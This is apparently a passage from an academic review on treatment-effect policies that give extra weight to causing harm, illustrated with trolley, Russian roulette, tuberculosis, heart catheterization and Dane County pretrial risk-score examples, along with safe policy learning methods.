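Parnas and colleagues take the preference as given, whereas *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* covers the case where an analyst has to learn it by asking people to compare outcomes. The paper aims to estimate the treatment effect that combines people's preferences with the distribution of outcomes, so knowing precisely how people compare two outcomes that rarely occur would improve the estimate little.

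## Theory: whether harming a patient may count for more than failing to help

A hospital that knew exactly how many patients a drug would help and how many it would harm would still have to decide whether each harmed patient should count for more than each helped one. Statisticians disagree about this. Some see the extra weight as the mathematical form of an old moral principle, while others think it leads to more deaths and can produce absurd choices.

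### The case for extra weight

Ben-Michael and colleagues introduce the idea with the trolley problem. A driver whose brakes have failed can stay on the main track and kill five people, or turn onto a side track and kill one. Anyone who counts only deaths would turn, but someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may hesitate. The principle "do no harm" rests on the same view.

Judges have to weigh liberty against public safety. In Koch and Imai's bail example, one extra penalty is for needless harshness, which harms the arrestee, and the other is for causing a crime, which harms the public. Requiring bail can also cause crime. Imai and colleagues allow for arrestees who would commit a new crime only if the judge required cash bail, as well as those who would commit one only if the judge did not.

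Another argument is that survival rates may not show which patients a treatment harms. Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug for a deadly disease, an example that Dawid and Senn (2023) examine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. In a randomized trial, 49 percent of patients survive with the drug and 21 percent without it, among men and women alike. In records from outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 70 percent of each sex choose the drug. Of the men who choose it, 70 percent survive, and these survivors make up 49 percent of all men. The survival rate when every man gets the drug is also 49 percent, so the men who would have declined it must all die if they take it. The rest of the table follows from the same reasoning.

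| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug harms no women, but giving it to all men would kill 21 percent of them, who would have lived without it. An analyst who looked only at the trial would treat men and women alike, which Koch and Imai consider ethically problematic.

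### Russian roulette

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) applies the extra weight on harm to a choice with an obvious answer. A player can keep a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or switch to one that kills with probability 1/7, and whether one gun would kill the player is independent of whether the other would. A death that the switch causes counts as −1 and a life that it saves counts as +0.5, so harm weighs twice as much as help. On average, 42 players divide up as follows.

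| Players | With the first gun | With the second gun | Utility of switching, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Live | Live | 0 |
| 6 | Die | Live | +0.5 |
| 5 | Live | Die | −1 |
| 1 | Die | Die | 0 |

The total is 3 − 5 = −2, or −1/21 per player, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense.

With these weights, the player should refuse any alternative gun unless its risk of death is below 1 in 11, so a slightly safer gun would not justify switching. The choice also depends on which gun the player starts with, because someone who already has the safer one should keep it too. The extra weight on harm never leads to a change for the worse, but it does favor leaving things as they are.

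The choice of default, meaning what counts as leaving things as they are, therefore matters. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a case in which Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. She does not harm him if the default is that she keeps them, but she does if she was obliged to give them to him. A hospital choosing between two established drugs would have to pick one as the default before it could say which of them does harm.

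To fix this, Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the outcome as a chance event instead of a fixed fact about the player. Before the cylinder spins, a player's chance of survival is 5/6 with one gun and 6/7 with the other. Halving the difference gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which favors the safer gun. They keep the original calculation for cases where the outcome depends on who the patient is. In their example, a snakebite antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails for the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. Switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, so a doctor who gives harm extra weight could refuse to switch.

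It is hard to see why a patient with a snakebite would agree. Patients who don't know their own genes face a 1/6 or a 1/7 risk of death, just like the player, and have the same reason to prefer 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe an intermediate case, in which a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 but can choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcome as chance. Which calculation to use therefore depends on why someone objects to harm.

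They suggest that a society might accept some bad decisions to apply a principle like "do no harm" consistently, so they don't entirely reject giving extra weight to harm.

### Extra deaths and unobservable harms

Dawid and Senn do reject it, and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided." Their main ethical objection is simple. Treating patients whenever the drug raises their chance of survival saves the most lives, so any rule that leads to different decisions costs lives. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug would save 49 percent of men and kill 21 percent. If harm counts three times as much as help, no man gets the drug, and 21 percent of men survive instead of 49 percent. (If harm counts only twice as much, they all still get it.)

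A hospital could do better than either policy by asking each man whether he would choose the drug and following his answer, which would save 70 percent of the men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use the example to answer Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual reasoning reveals the harm to men. Analysts can also detect it from ordinary treatment effects by estimating them separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would decline it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with a trial and matching observational records, the two kinds of analysis detect harm in exactly the same cases. This proof weakens the argument that survival rates hide harm, but it doesn't affect the argument from "do no harm," because it concerns whether a drug harms anyone, not how much that harm should count.

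In an earlier article, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud question whether the mathematical version of "do no harm" matches what the principle means. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. The two decisions differ only if giving a drug counts as doing something and withholding it does not. They add that in modern medical ethics, doctors must also avoid imposing undue risks, and that doctors meet this duty by taking due care. If two treatments have the same death rate, a doctor can take due care and prescribe either, even though some patients would have survived only on the other one.

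Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check how much counterfactual utility a policy produced, because nobody ever learns which type each patient was. A government that used such a utility would impose a belief in patient types that no evidence can confirm. They say they are not promoting either approach, but warn that policies based on counterfactual utilities will generally lead to more deaths.

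The extra deaths alone are not a decisive objection, because any utility that accounts for side effects or money can also lead to extra deaths, and most people accept some of them. But patients can notice when they avoid a side effect, whereas a hospital that withholds a drug to avoid killing people can't tell which of its survivors the drug would have killed.

### Preferences that go in a circle

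In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a different problem, which arises when there are three treatments. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
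| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it would harm. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, regardless of how each patient's outcomes under the two options are related. At least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The hospital would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

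Decision theorists call such preferences intransitive. The traditional worry is that someone who has them could become a "money pump", paying a little for each switch forever without ending up with anything better.

Helping and harming count equally in this example, so extra weight on harm doesn't cause the cycle. The cycle arises because the hospital counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, which makes escaping death count the same as escaping nausea. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the problem doesn't occur when there are only two outcomes, such as survival and death. If harm then counts at least as much as help, every switch worth making raises the survival rate, so a series of such switches can never return to its starting point.

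A standard utility avoids cycles because each treatment gets its own average score, but the ranking of treatments still depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed.

### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities against the charge of incoherence. The usual test of coherence comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions, or axioms, for preferences between gambles:

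- **Completeness:** a person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go in a circle.
- **Independence:** if a person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third doesn't change that.
- **Continuity:** if a gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is better than it and some mixture is worse.

People whose preferences meet all four conditions choose as if they were maximizing the average of some utility function, and the converse is also true.

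The axioms do not specify what a gamble consists of. In the usual version, a gamble is described by the chance of each realized outcome, such as 60 percent survival. Koch and colleagues describe it more fully, by the chance of each combination of the action taken and all the potential outcomes. For the hospital's severe cases, saving 10 patients in 100 and harming nobody is then a different gamble from saving 50 and killing 40, although 60 survive either way. A doctor who would give the drug only in the first case violates the axioms if gambles with the same survival rate count as the same gamble, but not under the fuller description. A counterfactual utility assigns a number to each combination, so anyone who maximizes its average satisfies the axioms.

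The same approach can explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Most also prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 dollars to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75 percent chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so switching to the riskier option violates independence if only the money counts. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret at missing the better prize can produce both preferences. This is evidence that people have such preferences, but it doesn't show that they should have them.

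Koch and colleagues also prove that adding a fifth axiom, under which the outcomes of actions not taken are irrelevant, leaves only standard utilities. Dawid and Senn in effect accept this axiom, while a doctor who gives harm extra weight has to reject it. Both positions are compatible with the original four axioms, so the disagreement is about the fifth.

Their criticism of Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is persuasive for the roulette game. Two formulas for the same utility can agree whenever a player's fate is certain but disagree when survival probabilities replace known fates. One formula favors the safer gun, and the other gives −1/21 again. The formula that favors the safer gun also makes the extra weight on harm irrelevant, because half of a positive gain is still positive. The player picks the gun with the better chance of survival, as under a standard utility.

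### From potential outcomes back to treatments

Koch and colleagues describe two ways of turning a counterfactual utility into a ranking of treatments. In a menu-dependent projection, the decision-maker scores each option only against the others currently on offer. Sawant and Stensrud's three pairwise comparisons work this way, and can produce a cycle. In a context-dependent projection, the decision-maker draws up a full list of options, scores each one against the whole list, and keeps those scores whichever options are on offer. Each option then has a single score, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. Koch and colleagues consider the context-dependent projection the natural way to choose among the three tuberculosis treatments.

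It can, however, make the preference between two options depend on a third, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a treatment gets one point for each of the other two that it beats in a given patient, and that a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent. The average scores are then 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. Giving no treatment ranks first, but strong antibiotics would rank first if the hospital took weak antibiotics off the list. A hospital might reasonably find this as hard to defend as a cycle, since its choice would depend on a drug it did not intend to use.

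### Bail with the same numbers

Koch and colleagues respond that the utility suits the roulette example poorly but can be reasonable elsewhere. They imagine a judge who can either release arrestees or require cash bail. Of the arrestees, 5/6 would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would if bail were required. If each arrestee's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6 arrestees in 42 and causes one for 5 in 42. If causing a rearrest counts twice as much as preventing one, the judge should release everyone. They find this sensible because a judge may care more about avoiding harm by the state than about preventing crime, and they cite the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Salerno* as recognizing the conflict between liberty and safety.

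This version is more convincing than the game, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Unlike the safer gun, which doesn't burden the player, bail takes away people's money or freedom. The utility borrowed from the game ignores this burden, assigning zero to the 30 in 42 arrestees who would avoid rearrest either way, even though bail wouldn't benefit them. Koch and colleagues note that a standard utility would also favor release if it subtracted enough for bail. Here, it only has to subtract more than 1/42 of the value of preventing a rearrest. A judge can therefore give weight to liberty without using a counterfactual utility.

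The independence assumption is also less plausible for arrestees than for guns. People likely to reoffend after release may well be likely to reoffend on bail too, in which case bail causes fewer rearrests than the example assumes. With harm counted double, release is better only if bail causes rearrests for more than 1 arrestee in 42, and court records cannot show whether it does.

The argument for extra weight is stronger for bail than for the snakebite case. Before anyone knows their genes, the safer antidote is better for every patient. With bail, the arrestee bears the harm and other people get most of the benefit, so a judge can't justify the policy to arrestees as improving their own prospects.

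### Whose view of harm

The axiomatic reply answers the charge of incoherence, provided outcomes under other actions may matter. It doesn't give anyone a reason to care about those outcomes or show how many patients a drug harms. Koch and colleagues think statisticians should leave the choice of utility to decision-makers and then work out which decisions are best under it.

Whose view of harm should guide the decision is still an open question. A patient who refuses a drug for fear that it will kill them applies their view only to themselves, while a health ministry that withholds the drug for the same reason applies its view to everyone, including patients who only want the best chance of survival. A hospital can often avoid this problem by giving patients the survival rates and letting them choose. But when a patient arrives unconscious, someone else has to choose based on their own view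 of harm.

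## Re-analysis of hospital records: heart catheterization under different costs of harm

Patients in intensive care are often too ill to say which risks they would accept, so doctors decide for them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the records of 5,735 such patients to study how much the best policy for right heart catheterization, a common procedure, depends on whether causing a death is judged worse than failing to prevent one. They varied only the utility function, the comparison policy and the kind of rule allowed, so any difference between the learned policies comes from those choices.

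### A disputed procedure

Doctors insert the catheter through a large vein into the right side of the heart and float it into the artery that leads to the lungs. There it measures pressures and how much blood the heart pumps. Rajaram, Desai and colleagues report in *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care* (2013) that hospitals adopted the catheter widely after 1970 without rigorous evidence that it helped critically ill patients. The catheter doesn't treat anything, so any effect on survival must come from complications or from what doctors do with the measurements.

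Many doctors were so sure of the value of right-heart catheterization that a randomized trial was hard to run. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* found 148 potentially eligible patients but randomized only 33. It excluded 52 because their doctors felt ethically obliged to use the catheter. Ten of the 16 patients with the catheter died, as did 9 of the 17 without it, but the trial was far too small to show whether the catheter helps or harms patients.

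Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, used observational data instead. They compared critically ill adults who got a catheter in their first 24 hours of intensive care with similar patients who did not. All had taken part in the SUPPORT study at five US teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994. The odds of dying within 30 days were 24 percent higher with the catheter (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 49 percent). The average hospital stay cost $49,300 with it and $35,700 without it. They found no group of patients who did better with the catheter, and the relative risk of death with the catheter was highest among those who had been most likely to survive.

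An editorial in the same issue called for a moratorium until someone ran a proper trial, according to Patient Care's *Rate pulmonary artery catheterization shows significant decline*. Several critical-care societies responded with a joint statement that there was no basis for a moratorium, as *Consensus statement calls for study of PACs* reports. In *DEBATE*, Tuman called the study scientifically flawed and saw no reason to change practice immediately. Masud, Mythen and Saville (1997), in *Does the SUPPORT study of the effectiveness of right heart catheterization represent*, objected that the study's patients did not represent everyone in intensive care. Part of the dispute was whether the baseline should be to stop using the catheter until there was evidence that it helped, as the editorial proposed, or to keep using it until there was better evidence that it did harm, as Tuman preferred.

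By the time *Trends in the use of the pulmonary artery catheter* (2007) appeared, there was substantial evidence that the catheter does not reduce mortality in critically ill patients. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Connors and colleagues, who found that the catheter was associated with higher mortality.

### Who got the catheter

Of the 5,735 patients, 2,184 got a catheter in the first 24 hours and 3,551 did not. Hirano and Imbens (2001), in *Estimation of Causal Effects using Propensity Score Weighting*, show that the two groups differed and that weighting by the estimated chance of getting a catheter made them more similar.

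| | Catheter | No catheter | Catheter, weighted | No catheter, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure with sepsis as main illness | 32% | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Average blood pressure | 68 | 85 | 77 | 77 |
| Severity score (APACHE) | 61 | 51 | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted chance of surviving two months | 56% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Do-not-resuscitate order on day 1 | 7% | 14% | 10% | 11% |

The recorded characteristics, which a panel of experts helped choose, include age, sex, race, income, insurance, diagnoses, medical history, vital signs and blood tests. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for 66 characteristics, 56 of them clinical, and estimated that the catheter raises 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The unadjusted difference is 7.4 points. Hirano and Imbens estimated an increase of 5.3 to 6.8 points using the more stable versions of their method.

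*High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation*, another re-analysis of the same patients, also reported an average effect that matched earlier estimates. But all these estimates assume no hidden confounding, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. Hirano and Imbens call it a very strong assumption that nobody can test. Connors and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded characteristic would have to raise both the risk of death and the risk of catheterization sixfold to make catheterization look harmful if it were actually beneficial. A weaker one could still exaggerate the harm. If doctors tended to choose the catheter for patients who looked sicker than their charts indicated, the learned policies would recommend it too rarely, and no choice of utility function would correct that.

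### Changing the cost of causing a death

Ben-Michael and colleagues split the records at random into three parts. For the patients in each part, they used models trained on the other two to predict the chances of surviving with the catheter, surviving without it, and receiving it. They combined these predictions with the actual outcomes into doubly robust scores. They also used the predicted survival rates to calculate an upper limit on how many patients of each kind the catheter could harm.

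They then fixed the gain from saving a life at 1, assigned no loss to the procedure itself, and varied the loss from causing a death, $u_l$, from 0.5 to 2. For each value of $u_l$, they searched for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy.

Under the first policies they considered, a patient gets the catheter if their predicted chance of surviving two months is below a threshold. One threshold applies to patients with a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to try to revive them if their heart stops, and another applies to everyone else.

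When $u_l$ is 1, causing a death is exactly as bad as failing to prevent one. The learned policy then uses the catheter for patients without a DNR order whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 percent, and for nobody with a DNR order. The estimated effect was also positive for patients without a DNR order whose chance of survival was above 80 percent, but a policy with a single threshold can't include them without also including the patients in between, whom the catheter seems to harm. Even with $u_l = 1$, the learned policy relies on a benefit that Connors and colleagues did not find in any group in the original study.

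As $u_l$ rises above 1, the threshold falls until nobody gets the catheter. The sickest patients are the last to lose it, because it can only kill patients who would have survived without it, and few of the sickest would have. Suppose it raises survival from 10 to 15 percent in one group and from 50 to 55 percent in another. It could harm at most 10 percent of the first group but 45 percent of the second. Even with that much harm, it is worth using in the first group until $u_l$ reaches 1.5, but in the second only until about 1.1.

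As $u_l$ falls below 1, the threshold rises. Eventually almost all patients without a DNR order get the catheter, and so do most patients with a DNR order, although the estimated effect on their survival is negative. Few people would defend a $u_l$ of 0.5, which makes causing a death half as bad as failing to prevent one. People are more likely to disagree about whether $u_l$ should be 1 or higher, where the choice is between using the catheter for some patients and using it for none.

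The analysis uses DNR orders to predict patients' outcomes but applies the same $u_l$ to everyone. A DNR order can also reflect what a patient wants, and patients who have refused resuscitation may well value survival and invasive care differently from others.

### The comparison policy

The utility function is only partly responsible for the swing from nearly everyone to no one. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared policies with always using the catheter when $u_l$ was below 1, and with never using it when $u_l$ was above 1. They left out the other combinations because, in theory, those lead back to the equal-cost policy, at least when policies can take any form. The full set of results looks like this:

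| Compared with | $u_l = 0.5$ | $u_l = 1$ | $u_l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always using it | Nearly everyone | Equal-cost policy | Equal-cost policy |
| Never using it | Equal-cost policy | Equal-cost policy | No one |
| The best possible policy | More patients, but none with a DNR order | Equal-cost policy | Fewer patients, but still some |

A hospital whose baseline is never using the catheter will not use it on more patients than the equal-cost policy does, however little weight it gives to harm. If its baseline is always using the catheter, giving more weight to harm than to help won't make it more cautious. Supporters and critics of the moratorium could therefore have agreed on the records and on a $u_l$ of 2 but reached different policies because they used different baselines.

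The bottom right cell needs a correction. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that when $u_l$ is 2, patients *with* a DNR order and a low chance of survival still get the catheter. They probably meant patients without one, because the equal-cost policy gives the catheter to nobody with a DNR order, and putting more weight on harm should not add anyone.

### Decision trees

Thresholds on a single prediction leave out most of what doctors know, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also learned decision trees of depth 3. Such a tree recommends for or against the catheter based on the answers to up to three yes-or-no questions about the patient. Finding the best tree takes much longer as the number of characteristics grows, so they first selected the 10 clinical characteristics that best predicted how the catheter's effect varies.

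Again, fewer patients got the catheter as $u_l$ rose, and the change was less extreme when the comparison was with the best possible policy.

In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues used weighted sums of all 56 clinical characteristics instead of trees, and varied $u_l$ only from 0.65 to 1.2. Over that range, the policy changed from using the catheter for everyone to using it mainly for the few patients with a trauma diagnosis, chronic kidney disease or lung cancer. Fairly small differences of opinion about harm can therefore produce nearly opposite policies. When they compared against the best possible policy, though, the share of patients who got the catheter was relatively stable.

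### Harm, missed benefit and mortality

A hospital committee may find it hard to interpret a $u_l$ of 1.2. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated, for each tree policy, the largest share of all patients it could harm and the largest share it could fail to help.

| Who gets the catheter | Harmed, at most | Left unhelped, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no one | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Patients chosen by the equal-cost tree | 6% | 18% |
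| Almost everyone | 30% | Almost 0% |

The true shares could be much smaller. If everyone got the catheter, it would have to harm at least 4.5 percent of patients to explain the estimated rise in mortality, but the records are consistent with any share from 4.5 to 30 percent.

The effect on mortality is easier to determine because it depends only on the difference between the number helped and the number harmed. In the worst case, the equal-cost tree helps 25 − 18 = 7 percent of patients and harms 6 percent, so it prevents about 1 death per 100 patients compared with never using the catheter. If the true share harmed is lower, the share helped is lower by the same amount, so the difference is still about 1. Using the catheter for everyone helps 25 percent and harms 30 percent, which matches the estimated rise in mortality apart from rounding. Mortality is therefore lowest under the equal-cost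 policy, higher if nobody gets the catheter and highest if everyone does. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the same order.

A hospital that stops using the catheter because it gives extra weight to harm would thus accept about 1 more death per 100 patients to avoid causing up to 6. The records can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The evidence for the extra death is also weak, because the estimate comes from rounded figures and depends on finding patients who benefit. If Connors and colleagues were right that no group benefits, avoiding the catheter would cause no extra deaths, and people who disagree about how much weight to give harm could still agree to stop using it.

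### Setting a cap on harm

A committee that caps the share of patients harmed, and then leaves as few as possible unhelped, is implicitly choosing a $u_l$, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show. Using the catheter on patients with characteristics $x$ helps a share $\tau(x) + h(x)$ of them, but the share it harms, $h(x)$, takes up part of the cap. If $\lambda$ is the price of using up one unit of the cap, the catheter is worth using when

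$$\tau(x) + h(x) \ge \lambda\, h(x)$$

This is the same rule as before, with $u_g = 1$, no treatment cost and $u_l = \lambda$. A stricter cap makes each unit more valuable, so it means a higher $u_l$. A limit on the number of catheters would add a treatment cost in the same way.

For the tree policies, a worst-case cap of 6 percent gives the equal-cost policy. A lower cap implies that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one, and a higher cap implies the opposite. A cap of 10 percent would lead to more deaths than the equal-cost policy, though it may sound strict. The objective counts only patients left unhelped and ignores harm below the cap, so the hospital would keep adding patients until it reached the cap, including patients whom the catheter is more likely to harm than to help. With a cap of 30 percent, it could use the catheter for everyone.

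Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, avoid this problem by maximizing the average benefit under the cap. If the benefit is survival, a loose cap has no effect and the hospital gets the equal-cost policy. A tight cap works like extra weight on harm. Wu and colleagues propose three ways to handle the unknown true harm rate, and use the catheterization records to assess how far their policies could reduce harm compared with the doctors' actual decisions.

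A hospital that sets a cap on harm still has to weigh harm against help. The same 6 percent cap would imply a different $u_l$ at a hospital with different patients, so two hospitals with identical caps may be weighing harm differently without knowing it. A cap can also rule out every useful policy. In simulations from *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), no treatment threshold satisfied a 10 percent cap on harm. Even when treatment effects varied strongly between patients, the best attainable policy had a harm rate of around 40 percent and achieved only a modest part of the benefit. A committee in that position would have to raise the cap or give up most of the benefit, and to choose, it would need to decide how much worse it is to harm a patient than to fail to help one.

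## Re-analysis of existing scoring rules: bail recommendations and wartime security ratings

In the catheter study, patients with similar charts sometimes got different treatment because their doctors made different choices. Many public decisions instead follow a fixed scoring rule. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a pretrial risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment adds up points from an arrestee's record and flags anyone with 4 or more as at elevated risk of committing a violent crime. Because the rule has no exceptions, a county that wants a better one has to predict what would happen if it treated these people differently, without any records of having done so.

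### Learning from a rule without exceptions

A fixed rule leaves no hidden confounding, because the analyst knows exactly why each person got a flag. But the overlap assumption fails completely. *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* shows that standard methods then have no data for evaluating departures from the old rule. Inverse-propensity scoring would have to divide by zero for any departure. If the analyst counts those undefined terms as zero, every departure appears to achieve nothing and the old rule scores best. A doubly robust score has no observed outcomes to correct its outcome model, so it equals the model's prediction.

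Extrapolating outcomes across the cutoff can lead to a policy that is worse than keeping the old rule. In a simulation in the appendix, each person had one of ten risk levels, and the old rule acted on the top five. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and extended it to the other side. On average, the policies they learned this way were much worse than the old rule. A different curve might have done better, but any method of extrapolation would fail in some possible population.

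### Changing the rule only when the worst case is acceptable

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, use a more cautious method. Where a new policy agrees with the old one, they use the recorded outcomes. Where it differs, they calculate the range of outcomes that fit both the records and an assumption about how quickly effects can change from one kind of case to the next. They then choose the policy $\pi$ with the largest worst-case improvement over the old policy $\tilde\pi$:

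$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m}\;\{V(\pi, m) - V(\tilde\pi)\}$$

Here $m$ is any model of the outcomes that the records and the assumption allow. The old policy's improvement over itself is zero, so the method never chooses a policy that could do worse than the old one. If every alternative could do worse, the method keeps the old policy.

This is called safe policy learning, but the safety depends on the assumption about how effects change, and sampling error can still make a learned rule unsafe. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the safety also applies only to the policymaker's own utility function. A rule that is safe for a county official may therefore look reckless to someone who worries more about violent crime.

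Other researchers have worked on the sampling error. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, consider threshold rules and adopt a new one only if it beats the old one with a preset probability. *SNPL* (2025) requires guarantees on several goals at once. This could help when people care about different outcomes and can't agree on how to weigh them, although each added requirement makes it more likely that the old policy is kept.

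### The Dane County trial

The violent-crime flag uses the following points.

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current violent offense | 2, or 3 if the arrestee is 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

If an arrestee has a flag, the tool automatically recommends maximum supervision and cash bail, which the arrestee must pay to be released. Without a flag, the recommendation depends on two other scores, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing any new crime. The alternative to cash bail is a signature bond, which lets the arrestee go without a payment. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

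In a trial with one judge, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw a sheet with the tool's scores and recommendations at each first hearing. The judge saw the sheet in 948 of the 1,891 first arrests they analyzed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 percent of the arrestees missed a court date, 25 percent committed a new crime and 5 percent committed a new violent crime.

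The trial randomized who saw the scores but not the scores themselves, so it does not restore overlap. It does show the sheet's effect at each number of points. The supplemental appendix reports the following pattern.

| Points | Flag | Effect of the sheet on cash bail | Effect of the sheet on violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No | Little or none | Little or none |
| 4 | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
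| 5 | Yes | Up by more than 30 percentage points | No meaningful change |
| 6 | Yes | Up by more than 30 points, but not statistically significant | Down |

For people with 4 or 5 points, the data do not include what would have happened if the judge had seen a sheet without a flag.

### Raising the threshold

Ben-Michael and colleagues first kept the points as they were and looked for a better threshold. Their utility function is

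$$u(y, a) = u\,y - a$$

where $y$ is 1 if the arrestee commits no violent crime and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the tool flags them. The number $u$ is how many times worse a violent crime is than a flag. They thought it would be inappropriate for researchers to choose $u$, because it depends on what society values, so they tried a range.

They also had to assume how much the sheet's effect could change with each extra point. Among people without a flag, the estimated effect on violent crime changed by at most 1.6 percentage points from one total to the next. They multiplied this maximum by a safety factor between 1 and 10. With a factor of 3, for example, the effect of a sheet without a flag could differ by up to 4.8 percentage points between people with totals of 3 and 4.

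When $u$ is 7 or less, the threshold rises from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 means 95 percent fewer flags. When $u$ is above 7, the result depends on the safety factor, and at intermediate values the threshold stays at 4. An earlier draft, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), reported a simpler result: the threshold rose to 6 when a violent crime was weighted between 1 and 11 times as heavily as a flag, and the rule did not change at 11 times or more. The later version is the better guide because it shows how much the switching point depends on an assumption that the data cannot settle.

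The analysis had little chance of recommending more flags. Among people who were flagged, the estimated effect of the sheet jumps by 43 percentage points between 5 and 6 points. This estimate relies on few people, since only about one flagged arrestee in 20 had 6 points, but it means that the effect of a flag could also change by a large amount below 4 points. With a safety factor of 3, the data put essentially no limit on what flagging someone with 3 points would do. The worst case is therefore always very bad, and the threshold can't fall, however large $u$ is.

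### How high stakes protect the old rule

Dropping a flag raises utility by 1 for certain. Suppose that, in the worst case, it also raises the chance of a violent crime by $w$, which lowers expected utility by $u \times w$. The change is safe if $u \times w$ is at most 1, so the largest increase the method allows is $1/u$.

| Cost of a violent crime, in flags | Extra violent crimes tolerated per 100 flags dropped |
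|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 7 | 14 |
| 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 |

At a cost of 1, the county needs no data to decide, because dropping the flag would be acceptable even if it caused every person who lost the flag to commit a violent crime. At a cost of 7, the tolerated increase in violent crime is still nearly three times the overall rate in the trial. The lower part of the cost range that favors a higher threshold therefore represents views that few people hold, at least if a flag is only a mark on a sheet of paper.

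As $u$ rises, the tolerance shrinks but the uncertainty stays the same. Suppose the best estimate is that a flag prevents no violent crime, but the data can't exclude a reduction of 10 percentage points. A method that used only the best estimate would drop the flag at any value of $u$, because the flag has a downside and no estimated benefit. The safe method drops it only if $u$ is at most 10. Above that, it keeps the flag without any evidence that the flag works, because violent crime is weighted so heavily and the data are so imprecise.

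A county that has no flag would also keep its old rule, just as the hospitals each kept their current practice. To justify adding a flag, the county would have to show that it prevents at least $1/u$ violent crimes per person flagged. It cannot show this with data that cannot exclude zero effect, even if $u$ is 1,000. This caution is easiest to defend when the old rule has a good record. In Dane County, the trial found little sign that the flag has any effect for people with 4 points, yet they remain under the old rule until better evidence arrives.

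In an analysis in the appendix, the researchers let the rule use all the risk factors in the tool and made no allowance for sampling error. When they gave violent crime a heavy negative weight in the utility function, the new rule produced far more flags than the old one. With the usual allowance for sampling error, the same weight led back to the old rule.

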